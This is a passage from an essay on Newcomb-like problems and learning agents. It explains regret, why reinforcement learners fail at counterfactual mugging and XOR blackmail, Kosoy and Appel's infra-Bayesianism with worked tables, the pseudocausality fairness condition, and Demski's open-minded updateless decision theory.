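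Many learning theorists would judge that agent differently. They measure *regret*, the difference between the reward an agent received and the reward it could have received. They usually compare the agent with one that always took the best act, holding everything else fixed. An agent that takes the 0.5 then has a regret of 0.5 in every round, because the risky option would have given a reward of 1. Oesterheld and colleagues don't define rewards for options the agent doesn't take, so this regret can't be calculated in their theory.

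They show how misleading regret can be in a policy-reading version of Newcomb's problem. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, one-boxing is worth 1/4 + p/2 and two-boxing is worth p/4 more. The agent earns

1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p) × p/4

which increases from 1/4 when p is 0 to 3/4 when p is 1. Its regret, compared with always two-boxing against the same predictions, is p²/4. This also increases with p, so an agent that minimizes regret takes both boxes and earns as little as possible. The fault lies in comparing acts. If the agent compared its earnings with those of the best *policy*, it would minimize its regret by one-boxing.

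Two of these agents can learn to cooperate when they play the prisoner's dilemma with each other, even though each cares only about the reward in the current round. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast this with standard methods that minimize regret, which always end in defection. But they prove only that cooperation is possible. Their agents can converge to almost any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee alone.

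According to Oesterheld and colleagues, their agents generally choose as EDT recommends in simple Newcomb-like problems. But the agents don't start with conditional probabilities, and Oesterheld and colleagues know of no formal explanation by decision theorists of how to assign these in Newcomb-like problems. Their theory therefore partly meets Kosoy's demand that a theory of choice should include learning. However, it applies only in the limit, so it allows any behavior for the first million rounds. Its guarantee is also weak when the predictor reads the policy. With Bell and colleagues' rewards, the highest reward that any act guarantees is 5, from two-boxing, which is half of what one-boxers earn.

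### Rewards that never follow the act

Kosoy names counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail as problems in which reinforcement learning fails even with repetition. A learner that evaluates acts averages only the outcomes that follow its choices, but in these problems the benefit of the right policy comes on occasions when the learner doesn't face the choice.

Suppose the counterfactual mugger tosses its coin every day, asking for $100 after tails and handing over $10,000 after heads if the learner would have paid. The learner chooses only on tails days, when paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. The $10,000 arrives only on heads days, when the learner takes no action that could be credited with it. It therefore learns to refuse, although always paying would earn far more on average.

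Many reinforcement learners also credit an act with rewards from later rounds, but this doesn't help against a predictor that reads the current policy every day. A learner that pays on Monday just to explore still has the same policy, so its chance of receiving $10,000 on Tuesday is the same as if it had refused. If the mugger instead judged people by their record, a payment on Monday would cause later rewards, and a learner that looked far enough ahead would come to pay. But a follower of CDT would pay too, so this would no longer be a Newcomb-like problem.

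In XOR blackmail, a homeowner receives a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these is true: her house has termites, or she would pay. Suppose the problem is repeated every year with a new house, a 1% chance of termites and a predictor that foresees her choice perfectly. A learner in her place records what happens after each letter. It loses $1,000 whenever it pays, because the house is then sound, and $1,000,000 whenever it refuses, because the house then has termites. So it learns to pay, although always refusing would save it an average of $990 a year.

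The averages mislead it because they leave out the years without a letter, which for a learner that pays include every year with termites.

If the predictor reads only the policy, the learner gets this problem right. The letter is still evidence about termites, but once it has arrived, paying and refusing are followed by termites equally often, and refusing is $1,000 cheaper. Whether foreseeing the act helps or harms the learner therefore depends on the problem:

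| Repeated problem | Best policy | Predictor foresees each act | Predictor reads the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-box | Learns to one-box | Can settle only on two-boxing |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Learns to pay | Learns to refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | Learns to refuse | Learns to refuse |

In counterfactual mugging, the columns agree because the $10,000 depends on a forecast of an act that the learner cannot perform that day.

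A learner that averages its payoffs under each whole policy, including rounds in which it had no choice, would eventually find the best policy in every row. In counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail, it would then go against what EDT advises once the coin has landed or the letter has arrived, and behave like the updateless version of EDT. In XOR blackmail, refusing saves only $990 a year, while the cost of termites varies between nothing and $1,000,000, so the learner would need about 80,000 years under each policy before the difference was twice its standard error. It could learn much faster by leaving termite damage out of the comparison, but it would have to know already that its policy doesn't affect termites.

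## Learning when the predictor is too complex to model

A learner that tries out whole policies needs so many years with the termites because it knows nothing about how its world works. It would need far less experience if it started with hypotheses about its environment, used its observations to rule some out, and worked out the best policy for those that remained. In a Newcomb-like problem, at least one hypothesis would have to describe the predictor. Kosoy argues that no agent can have a complete hypothesis about something that contains a model of the agent. She and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose world is too complex for them to describe fully, and presented it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020).

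### Realizability

The usual guarantees for Bayesian learners depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. If it holds, the agent's predictions converge to what actually happens. If it doesn't, the agent can still update its credences, but they may be useless. Suppose the world consists of two bits, and the agent gives some credence to 00, 01 and 10 but none to 11. If the world is 11 and the agent sees that the first bit is 1, it becomes certain that the second bit is 0.

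The agent can't avoid this by considering every environment. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) cites theorems which imply that no agent can treat all environments as possible, let alone equally possible.

A policy that does well in every environment on the agent's list of hypotheses can also do very badly in a simple environment that isn't on it. David Matolcsi gives an example in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. One act has a loss of 0 and another has a loss of 1, whatever the agent observes. Under every hypothesis on the list, the chances of observing 0 or 1 depend only on the agent's current act. The agent takes the act with loss 1 for as long as its observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to the act with loss 0 when the pattern first breaks. In every environment on the list the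 pattern soon breaks, and the agent takes the worse act no more than about 2.2 times on average, but in an environment that always alternates, it takes the worse act forever.

In her interview on AXRP, Kosoy gives two reasons why a predictor makes realizability fail. First, self-reference creates a paradox, because an agent that could work out the prediction might do the opposite and make the prediction wrong. Second, an agent has to do calculations with all its hypotheses, so each must require less computation than the agent as a whole. A predictor that runs the agent's program needs at least as much computation as the agent, so it is too complex for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe completely.

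A program can print its own source code, and a compressed description can be much shorter than the thing it describes. These facts weaken the argument, which people sometimes make instead, that an agent can't contain a description of itself because the description would be as big as the agent. They don't weaken Kosoy's second reason, because an agent might have the predictor's whole program in memory and still be unable to find out what the program outputs before it has to choose.

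Kosoy concludes that dealing with predictors is a special case of dealing with a world the agent can't fully describe. This seems too strong for Newcomb's original problem. An agent can believe that the opaque box is full 99% of the time after one-boxing without knowing how the predictor works, and the averaging learner behaved much as if it believed this. Counterfactual mugging is harder because an ordinary hypothesis gives the probability of the next observation from only the acts and observations so far. When the coin lands heads, the $10,000 depends on an act the agent hasn't performed, so no hypothesis of this kind is correct for every policy the agent might have.

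### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

An infra-Bayesian agent has a list of hypotheses and a credence in each, as a Bayesian agent does, but its hypotheses can be incomplete. Kosoy's example is a world consisting of an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0, with no claim about the odd-numbered ones. A Bayesian would also have to assign the odd bits probabilities that she could calculate. Kosoy says Bayesian agents therefore have a dogmatic belief that the world is computationally simple. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions on which the even bits are certain to be 0, so the odd bits can follow any pattern, including one that no computer could generate.

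In the simplest version of the theory, each hypothesis is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. A convex set contains every mixture of any two distributions in it, and a closed set includes its boundary. For a single event, such a set is an interval of probabilities, for example from 0.3 to 0.45. Decision theorists had already studied these sets under the name "imprecise probability". Kosoy says her and Appel's main contribution was to connect them with reinforcement learning theory.

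The agent has no probabilities for the distributions in a set, so it can't average over them. It handles this Knightian uncertainty by assuming the worst. The value of a policy under a hypothesis is the lowest expected reward the policy gets under any distribution in the set.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* illustrates this with a gambling machine that has two arms. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round, and a hostile opponent may be choosing them. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, because its worst-case probability is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. A Bayesian agent needs a prior over the probabilities. With a uniform prior it also pulls the second arm, but with a prior concentrated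 on 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second, it pulls the first. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps pulling the second arm even if the first has paid better so far, because its hypothesis allows the opponent to make the first arm look good and then lower its probability of paying.

The agent assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves open, which keeps it from being paranoid. For example, anyone might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but one of the agent's hypotheses can specify that strokes are rare. An agent that learns this hypothesis won't plan its day around having one. To compare policies across hypotheses, the agent can average each policy's worst-case values, weighted by its credence in each hypothesis.

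Updating is more complicated than in Bayesian theory. The obvious method is to update every distribution in the set separately, but an agent that does this may abandon a plan that it thought best beforehand, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Kosoy and Appel wanted an update rule without this fault. Their solution was to give each distribution μ a weight λ and an extra amount b, which records the reward in courses of events that the observations have ruled out. The distribution then values a policy at λ times its expected reward, plus b. After an observation, the agent makes the replacement

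(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

and then rescales. Here g is the total reward of a course of events, and L is 1 for courses of events that fit the observation and 0 for the rest. The first part removes what can no longer happen, as ordinary updating does. The second part adds the expected reward from the removed possibilities to b, so that it still counts.

### Newcomb's problem with an unspecified prediction

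Suppose an agent's only hypothesis about Newcomb's problem is that the opaque box may be full or empty. The worst case is then nothing for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent takes both boxes. It will take one box only if its hypothesis connects the prediction with the choice.

With an infallible predictor, the hypothesis leaves open which policy the predictor expects. It also treats any course of events in which the agent does something else as a contradiction:

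| | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | Contradiction |
| Two-box | Contradiction | $1,000 |

Kosoy and Appel originally used the "Nirvana trick", which assigns infinite reward to contradictions. One-boxing then yields either $1,000,000 or infinity, so its worst case is $1,000,000. The worst case for two-boxing is $1,000, so the agent takes one box. The agent never chooses an act for the sake of the infinite reward, because it looks only at the worst case. If contradictions had an infinitely *bad* reward instead, every policy would have the same worst case, and the agent would have no reason to prefer any of them.

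The newer version of the theory doesn't use infinite rewards. It replaces probability distributions with *contributions*. A contribution gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, like a probability, but the numbers may add up to less than 1. The missing amount can represent the probability of a contradiction. A hypothesis uses a closed, convex set of contributions. The set includes zero and, for every contribution in it, all smaller contributions.

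This version measures losses from 0 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst, and the worst case is the highest expected loss in the set. Missing weight adds nothing to the expected loss, so it counts as if the best outcome had happened. Let $1,000,000 be a loss of 0 and $1,000 a loss of 1. The agent's expected loss is then:

| | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing | Worst case |
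|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 (all weight lost) | 0 |
| Two-box | 0 (all weight lost) | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 |

If the game is repeated, each round starts with the prediction unspecified again. An agent that achieves low regret under every hypothesis on its list must therefore learn to one-box if the list includes this hypothesis.

An ordinary hypothesis would have worked just as well here. The worst case always comes from the prediction that matches what the agent does, so the agent behaves as if one-boxing led to a full box and two-boxing to an empty one. The averaging learner reached the same result without this machinery, but the two problems it got wrong are more important tests.

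### The termite letter and the coin toss

In XOR blackmail, let $1,000,000 of termite damage be a loss of 1 and a payment of $1,000 a loss of 0.001. The chance of termites is 1%. A predictor that expects the homeowner to pay sends the letter when the house is sound, and one that expects her to refuse sends it when the house has termites. Her expected losses are:

| | Predictor expects payment | Predictor expects refusal | Worst case |
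|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 | 0.99 × 0 = 0 (0.01 of the weight lost) | 0.01099 |
| Never pays | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 (0.99 of the weight lost) | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

Suppose a homeowner always pays if the letter comes, but the predictor expects her to refuse. In 99% of cases the house is sound, no letter comes and she loses nothing. In the other 1% the letter comes and she pays, which contradicts the prediction, so that 1% of the weight disappears. This prediction can't be her worst case, because she loses more when the predictor correctly expects her to pay.

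So she refuses. In dollars, the two worst cases are again $10,990 and $10,000. Unlike the averaging learner, the infra-Bayesian agent also counts the years without a letter.

In counterfactual mugging, let gaining $10,000 be a loss of 0 and paying $100 a loss of 1. Gaining nothing is then a loss of 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990. The predictor asks for money after tails and may give it after heads:

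| | Predictor expects payment | Predictor expects refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495 (tails lost) | 0.5 |
| Never pays | 0.5 × 0 = 0 (tails lost) | 0.5 × 0.990 + 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.990 | 0.990 |

Paying is much better. A loss of 0.5 on this scale means an average gain of $4,950, and a loss of 0.990 means no gain.

When the agent has to pay, the coin has already landed tails, but the update rule keeps it from changing its mind. Suppose rewards are measured in dollars. If the predictor expects payment, heads would have brought $10,000 with probability 0.5, so the update sets b to $5,000. Tails keeps a weight of 0.5, so paying is worth 0.5 × −$100 + $5,000, or $4,950. If the predictor expects refusal, heads would have brought nothing, so b is zero and refusing is worth nothing. In the other two combinations the agent contradicts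 the prediction, and because contradictions get infinite reward, they can't be the worst case. The agent still compares $4,950 with nothing, as it did before the toss, and it pays. An agent that follows EDT or CDT has dropped the $5,000 from its calculation by this point.

The method also handles a variant of the transparent boxes in which the predictor leaves the second box empty only if it expects the agent to take both boxes on finding it empty. The infra-Bayesian agent adopts the best policy, which is to take both boxes if the second is full and only the second if it is empty, even though an empty box would leave it with nothing. Because the agent would not take both boxes on finding the second one empty, an infallible predictor fills it, and the agent leaves with $1,001,000.

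### When the worst case gives the right answer

In each of these problems, the policy with the best worst case also had the best average result. This wasn't guaranteed, because the worst case could have come from a prediction that didn't match the agent's policy. That nearly happened in counterfactual mugging, where an agent that always pays has an expected loss of 0.5 if the predictor expects payment and 0.495 if the predictor expects refusal.

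Gelb's series of posts *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) ends with a theorem about when the two answers agree. The theorem covers problems that specify the probability of each next observation, given the agent's policy and the observations so far. A policy is optimal for such a problem if it has the lowest expected loss. For any such problem, we can write a hypothesis like the ones above, which leaves the predicted policy open and removes the weight of contradictions.

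The theorem applies to problems that satisfy a condition called pseudocausality, which means, roughly, that outcomes don't depend on what the agent would do after observations that have probability zero. For these problems, the lowest worst-case loss under the hypothesis approaches the lowest expected loss in the problem as the agent gives more and more weight to later rounds. Policies that are optimal under the hypothesis in this limit are also optimal for the problem. All the problems worked through above satisfy pseudocausality, but the usual transparent version of Newcomb's problem does not if the predictor is infallible.

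Repetition helps because mistaken predictions lose weight in every round. If the predictor wrongly expects an agent to refuse, that prediction loses half its weight with each coin toss, leaving less than a thousandth after ten tosses. Any losses from such predictions soon carry almost no weight.

Kosoy told AXRP that philosophers and researchers had proposed updateless decision theory for problems like these but never fully formalized it, and that infra-Bayesianism gives a completely formal solution to at least a very large class of them. On the problems in the tables, an infra-Bayesian agent chooses as FDT recommends. It needs a hypothesis about what happens under each policy, but not a diagram of logical dependence, which nobody knows how to learn.

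### Whether the answer is put in by hand

A sceptic will say that the modeler has built the answer into this solution. In the table for Newcomb's problem, she marks two of the four cells as contradictions, gives them infinite reward, and then uses a rule that ignores infinite rewards. She could have crossed out the two cells instead. That would leave $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, and any sensible rule would recommend one-boxing.

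Kosoy first replies that the theory no longer needs the Nirvana trick, since contradictory courses of events can lose their weight instead. This is tidier, but I don't think it answers the objection, because the modeler still decides which ones lose it.

Her second reply is that the theory is meant to describe agents that learn, so the objection misses its purpose. Ordinary reinforcement learners fail in some repeated Newcomb-like problems. An infra-Bayesian learner provably converges to the best reward if the problem satisfies pseudocausality and the right hypothesis is among those the learner considers.

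In Newcomb's problem, the infra-Bayesian calculation gives the same answer as evidential decision theory (EDT) does for an agent certain that the predictor never errs. In other Newcomb-like problems, applying the same infra-Bayesian rule about contradictions gives the best policy in cases that EDT or causal decision theory (CDT) gets wrong. But updateless EDT also gives the best policy in these cases, without worst-case reasoning or probabilities that sum to less than one.

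Infra-Bayesianism adds a way to test such a hypothesis against others. An agent could have one hypothesis on which an infallible predictor foresees its policy, and another on which somebody fills the opaque box by tossing a coin. If the agent one-boxes ten times and finds the box full each time, that result had only a 1 in 1,024 chance under the coin hypothesis. The two hypotheses predict different observations, so the agent can learn which is better. Kosoy's theory therefore at least addresses her complaint about models that nobody could learn, but it doesn't explain how the agent comes to consider the predictor hypothesis in the first place.

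She also admits that the theory describes what a good learner should achieve and isn't an algorithm. It's easy to find an algorithm that eventually succeeds, because a standard adversarial bandit algorithm can treat each policy as a separate arm and try them all. She thinks this misses the point because it reduces learning to blind trial and error, as averaging whole policies did. A good learner would exploit regularities in its environment, and we can measure how well it does so by how quickly its regret shrinks.

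### What a learner can be sure of

Under infra-Bayesianism, an agent's regret for a hypothesis is the difference between its worst-case loss under that hypothesis and the lowest worst-case loss any policy could achieve. A list of hypotheses is *learnable* if there is a way of choosing actions whose average regret per round approaches zero under every hypothesis on the list as the agent's time horizon grows.

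Not every list of hypotheses is learnable. Suppose that under one hypothesis, the agent goes to heaven forever if its first move is left and to hell forever if it is right, and that under another the directions are reversed. No policy does well under both. Matolcsi points out that neither classical learning theory nor infra-Bayesianism has a good account of what to do when a mistake may be irreversible.

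Without such traps, the results are better. The simplest case is a bandit, a choice among acts whose results depend only on the current act, like the arms of a gambling machine. In the infra-Bayesian version, a hypothesis gives a set of distributions for each act. An agent can learn any list of such hypotheses by averaging the results of each act and exploring less and less often. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees that some act loses at most 0.4 a round on average. The agent's average for this act will settle at 0.4 or below, however an opponent chooses from the set. If the agent's usual act has a higher average loss, the agent switches, so in the long run it loses no more than 0.4 a round.

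Kosoy has proved that the agent can also learn when its acts have lasting effects, provided that each hypothesis has a finite number of hidden states and the agent can always get from any state to any other. Matolcsi reports that Kosoy's regret bounds for infra-Bayesian bandits are similar to those for ordinary bandits. Gelb's series also covers bounds for problems in which the agent can see the current state and each act leads to a set of possible distributions over the next state.

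These results apply to hypotheses that are sets of ordinary distributions. Counterfactual mugging requires more general hypotheses, with hidden states and missing weight. Before her work on bandits came out, Kosoy wrote that nobody had proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for these more general hypotheses, though she thought it very likely that one existed.

Matolcsi describes the guarantees as currently "pretty weak" when the agent has no complete hypothesis about its world, but better than the classical ones. One of his examples uses the square-free numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and so on), which are not divisible by any square above 1. The agent observes a 1 in every square-free round and a 0 in all the remaining rounds. Suppose that each 1 brings a loss of 10, whatever the agent does, and that the agent also has a choice between an act with no loss and a foolish one with a loss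 of 1.

A classical learner whose hypotheses have finitely many states considers the square-free sequence almost impossible, so it can have low regret under all its hypotheses and still choose the foolish act whenever the sequence appears. An infra-Bayesian learner may have an incomplete hypothesis that fits, such as "every round divisible by 4 or 9 shows a 0", which leaves the other rounds unspecified. If the agent never acts foolishly, its worst case under this hypothesis is a 1 in all the unspecified rounds, which are two thirds of the total, and it loses about 6.67 a round. If it acted foolishly whenever it saw the square-free sequence, an opponent could show it that sequence. About 61% of the rounds would then show a 1, and the agent, acting foolishly, would lose about 7.08 a round. Low regret therefore rules out this mistake, even though none of the agent's hypotheses fully describes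 the sequence.

The argument works only because the incomplete hypothesis explains nearly all the good rounds. Suppose instead that the agent has only bandit hypotheses and sees strict alternation between 0 and 1. If the agent acted foolishly throughout, it would lose an average of 6 a round. On a hypothesis that lets an opponent produce this pattern, the opponent could show a 1 every time, and the agent would lose 10 a round. The alternating pattern is much better than this worst case, so low regret doesn't prevent the agent from acting foolishly whenever it sees this pattern.

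Matolcsi turns this into a story about a man who has learned that a hot stove burns him and expects everything else to be as bad as possible. Rain and a stubbed toe fit his expectations. When the rain stops, he suspects a trick to get him to touch the stove, and he keeps his hand away. Then he finds a coin in his pocket. The day is now going better than a trick would explain. None of his hypotheses covers this, so he may as well touch the stove.

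Matolcsi doubts that adding hypotheses that limit how bad the rest of the world is on average would solve the problem. If the limit applies over a fixed number of rounds, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually violate it. If it applies over the agent's whole life, the agent may have to spend much of its life testing the hypothesis, and the proofs of learnability no longer apply. He thinks the agent would probably need a very broad list of detailed hypotheses, which brings back some of the original difficulty.

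### The first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes what its authors call the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for problems without lasting states. A set of distributions usually has infinitely many members, but the agent needs to store only the corners of the set, because one of them always gives the worst case. When the set has only one member, the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian learner.

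The paper says that the agent had nothing to learn in its test on Newcomb's problem. It did learn in a separate test with two arms, which had no predictor. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary credences about which arm pays better, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents have a prior for both. The results for agents that always took the act they rated highest were:

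| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than the Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than the one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution increased its regret because it kept avoiding the better arm in case that arm was a trap. Choosing the worse arm in a safe world adds an average of 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such choices.

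This is useful evidence about the downsides of caution, but it doesn't involve the problem that motivated the theory, because neither agent had to act in a world too complex for it to describe. The misinformed Bayesian agent gave the risky worlds a credence of 1%, so the true world was among its hypotheses from the start. In the Newcomb test, the agent had a complete and correct description of the predictor.

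## Which Newcomb-like problems a learning agent can be expected to solve

Kosoy's guarantee for infra-Bayesian learners covers only problems that satisfy pseudocausality. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem doesn't satisfy it if the predictor is infallible. This may be a fault in either the theory or the problem.

### Why some problems don't count

In the 2010 paper that introduced timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky describes an agent that always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet. In his example, a rich eccentric inspects agents' programs and gives $1,000,000 to every agent that chooses this way. Each agent then picks between an apple worth $1 and a banana worth $2. The alphabetical agent takes the apple and leaves with $1,000,001, while sensible agents leave with $2. An agent that takes the apple because it likes apples doesn't get the prize either, since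 the eccentric pays only for alphabetical reasoning.

Someone could design a problem to reward any quirk, such as choosing alphabetically, but that wouldn't make the quirk rational, so losing counts against a theory only if the problem is fair. But defenders of every theory are tempted to call problems unfair where their theory does badly, as Lewis did when he said that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. A fairness condition therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on which theory wins.

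Under the strictest of three possible conditions on a problem, what happens next can depend only on what has happened so far and what the agent does now. Under pseudocausality, the intermediate condition, outcomes can also depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances, if those circumstances could have arisen. Under the most permissive condition, outcomes can depend on the agent's whole policy, including its responses to things that never happen. Kosoy says that pseudocausality is a weaker condition than CDT requires and a slightly stronger one than FDT is supposed to require.

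| Problem | Acts only | Pseudocausality | Whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, predictor foresees the act | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Counterfactual mugging | Unfair | Fair | Fair |
| XOR blackmail | Unfair | Fair | Fair |
| Transparent boxes, predictor right 99% of the time | Unfair | Fair | Fair |
| Transparent boxes, infallible predictor | Unfair | Unfair | Fair |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, infallible driver | Unfair | Unfair | Fair |
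| Prize for choosing alphabetically | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |

Newcomb's problem passes every test in the table, so a causal decision theorist would want a stricter one, requiring that outcomes depend only on what the act causes.

Which circumstances "could have arisen" depends on the agent's policy. An agent may not learn that its policy is bad if the policy never leads to the observation at which it differs from the best one. If the driver in the desert is infallible, a traveler who would refuse to pay never reaches the city. Her experience is the same as that of a traveler who would pay but whom a fallible driver misjudged, so she never learns from it what is wrong with her policy.

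In one variant of the transparent boxes problem, the predictor considers what the agent would do on finding the second box *empty*. Kosoy counts this variant as fair. The bad policy is to take both boxes in that case, and an agent with this policy finds the second box empty and takes both, so its mistake is visible in what happens.

### Transparent boxes with and without mistakes

An infra-Bayesian agent fails the version with an infallible predictor. In this version, the predictor considers what the agent would do if it found the second box full. As before, the agent's hypothesis does not specify what the prediction is, and a contradiction counts as the best possible outcome. If the second box is empty, the agent takes both boxes.

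| Agent's response to a full box | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-box | Contradiction | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In the top row, a predictor that wrongly expects two-boxing leaves the box empty, so the agent can never prove it wrong. Because the agent can't rule out this mistake, both policies are worth $1,000 in the worst case, and the agent has no reason to prefer the one that would earn $1,000,000.

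Now suppose that the predictor puts the wrong contents in the box 1% of the time. If it wrongly expects a one-boxer to take both, the box is still full in 1% of rounds. The agent then leaves the $1,000 behind, which contradicts the prediction, and the prediction loses 1% of its weight. If the mistake persisted for 460 rounds, it would have less than a hundredth of its original weight. In the long run, the worst case therefore comes from correct predictions, and the agent learns to one-box. (A learner that only keeps an average for each act fails even here, because once the box is full, taking both always brings $1,000 more.)

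With an error rate of one in a million, the same loss of weight would take about 4.6 million rounds. So a learner with an ordinary lifetime would hardly notice the difference between an infallible predictor and a nearly infallible one, even though the pseudocausality condition separates them sharply.

### Observations that should never occur

Kosoy defends pseudocausality by appealing to how learning works. A learner has several hypotheses, and when it observes something that one of them rules out, it has to discard that hypothesis and act on the others. In problems that violate pseudocausality, she argues, the best policy may require the agent to keep acting on a hypothesis after observing something to which that hypothesis assigned probability zero. She considers such an agent "too updateless."

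An agent that has always taken both boxes and always found the second one empty might one day see, before choosing, that the second box is full. This would be impossible if the predictor were infallible and the agent were about to take both. The agent naturally begins to doubt that the predictor is infallible, and under most other explanations, taking both boxes brings an extra $1,000. It therefore takes both, although a policy of taking only the second box would have made it rich.

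This argument is weaker for an agent that already intends to leave the $1,000 behind. Such an agent expects a full box and sees one, so it has no hypothesis to discard. The full box is impossible only for agents that would take both boxes. Kosoy's argument can therefore explain why a two-boxer might never learn to take only one box, but it doesn't show that a one-boxer has failed to learn.

Kosoy soon corrected part of her argument, in which she had misdescribed another version of her theory. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel give the agent hypotheses about both computations and the physical world, and derive from each hypothesis which computations the universe runs. In an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, she explains that such an agent knows its own source code and searches the hypothetical universe for places where that code is running.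 The agent should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there.

She now says that an agent of this kind would one-box in a repeated version of the transparent problem, even with an infallible predictor. Pseudocausality is therefore not quite the right fairness condition for it. But she also says that it would sometimes choose differently from a fully updateless agent. In one of her examples, the agent sees a light that is always red, presses button A or button B, and then plays Newcomb's game. The predictor fills the opaque box if and only if the agent would one-box after seeing a green light and pressing A, or would one-box after seeing a green light and pressing B.

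An updateless agent plans to one-box after green, takes both boxes after red, and gets $1,001,000. The physicalist agent might take both boxes whatever it remembers seeing, because a memory of green would convince it that all its assumptions about the world needed revising. If it does, it gets $1,000. Seeing green is impossible under every policy here, so Kosoy's original argument applies without the earlier qualification.

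A commenter who debated this with Kosoy said that learning agents should learn to solve such problems despite the difficulties. Kosoy answered that there is "probably a literal impossibility theorem lurking there", but nobody has proved one. She also allows that the right condition might lie somewhere between pseudocausality and what updateless theories require, and mentions variants of infra-Bayesianism that handle more problems but may be contrived. Without an impossibility theorem, pseudocausality marks only the limit of what one type of learner provably achieves, which is a weaker reason for calling the remaining problems unfair than such a theorem would be.

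### Keeping to a plan and learning from experience

Kosoy reports that the researcher Scott Garrabrant sees the same conflict but resolves it the other way. He is willing to give up Bayesian updating for reflective consistency, which means that an agent never has reason to wish it would choose differently later.

Garrabrant gives an everyday example of a sensible refusal to update. Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job in California, where he would love to live. If he doesn't get it, he and his wife Alice will move to either Boston or Atlanta. Bob prefers Boston, and Alice prefers Atlanta, but less strongly. They agree on Atlanta because Bob will probably get the move to California that he wants. When the job falls through, they still move to Atlanta, although they would have chosen Boston if California had never been a possibility.

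The couple gave the bad news a 20% chance when they made their plan. The example therefore supports paying the counterfactual mugger after tails, which Kosoy also wants agents to do. It gives much less support to keeping a plan after observing something the planner had ruled out.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that an agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) can be too updateless even when nothing impossible happens. In its example, an agent starts with a 50% credence that it will find itself in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way, which means refusing to pay counterfactual muggers on Earth. Suppose the reward is $6,000, and paying the mugger on Earth is worth $4,950 on average, as in the original problem. By the agent's initial credences, refusing is worth 0.5 × $6,000 = $3,000 and paying is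 worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475, so it refuses. Even after decades on Earth without seeing a lizard, the agent still judges its policy by the original 50% credence.

A commenter objected that ordinary Bayesians have the same problem, since one might avoid apples for life if she started out strongly believing in a god who rewards this after death. Demski replied that the updateless agent is worse off. Evidence can lower a Bayesian's credence in the god, and so the god's influence on her choices, but for an updateless agent only the initial credence counts. To learn, an agent needs a broad range of initial hypotheses, which will include many lizards.

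Several writers have looked for a compromise. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose that when an agent becomes aware of a possibility it had never thought of, it should revise its initial credences and use them to reconsider its plan. Demski suggests a requirement called Eventual Learning. At any time, the agent follows the policy that was best according to its beliefs at some earlier time, and that earlier time must keep moving forward without limit.

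For example, an agent might always use the beliefs it had at half its present age. At 40, it meets a mugger who has just tossed a coin. At 20 it knew a good deal about muggers but nothing about this coin, so it pays. Suppose the mugger returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same toss, and would have brought $10,000 every week if the coin had landed heads. A fully updateless agent pays for as long as he keeps coming, but this agent stops at 80, when the beliefs it uses include the result of the toss.

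Demski also sketches a compromise, in what he calls a toy analysis, based on bargaining between the two ways the coin could have landed. Suppose the agent has $500 and the mugger will come five times. Under a standard bargaining rule, the agent chooses the number of payments that maximizes the product of the amounts it would have after heads and after tails. If it pays twice, it ends up with $300 after tails and would have had $20,500 after heads. The product, 6,150,000, is higher than for any other number of payments, so the agent should pay twice under this rule.

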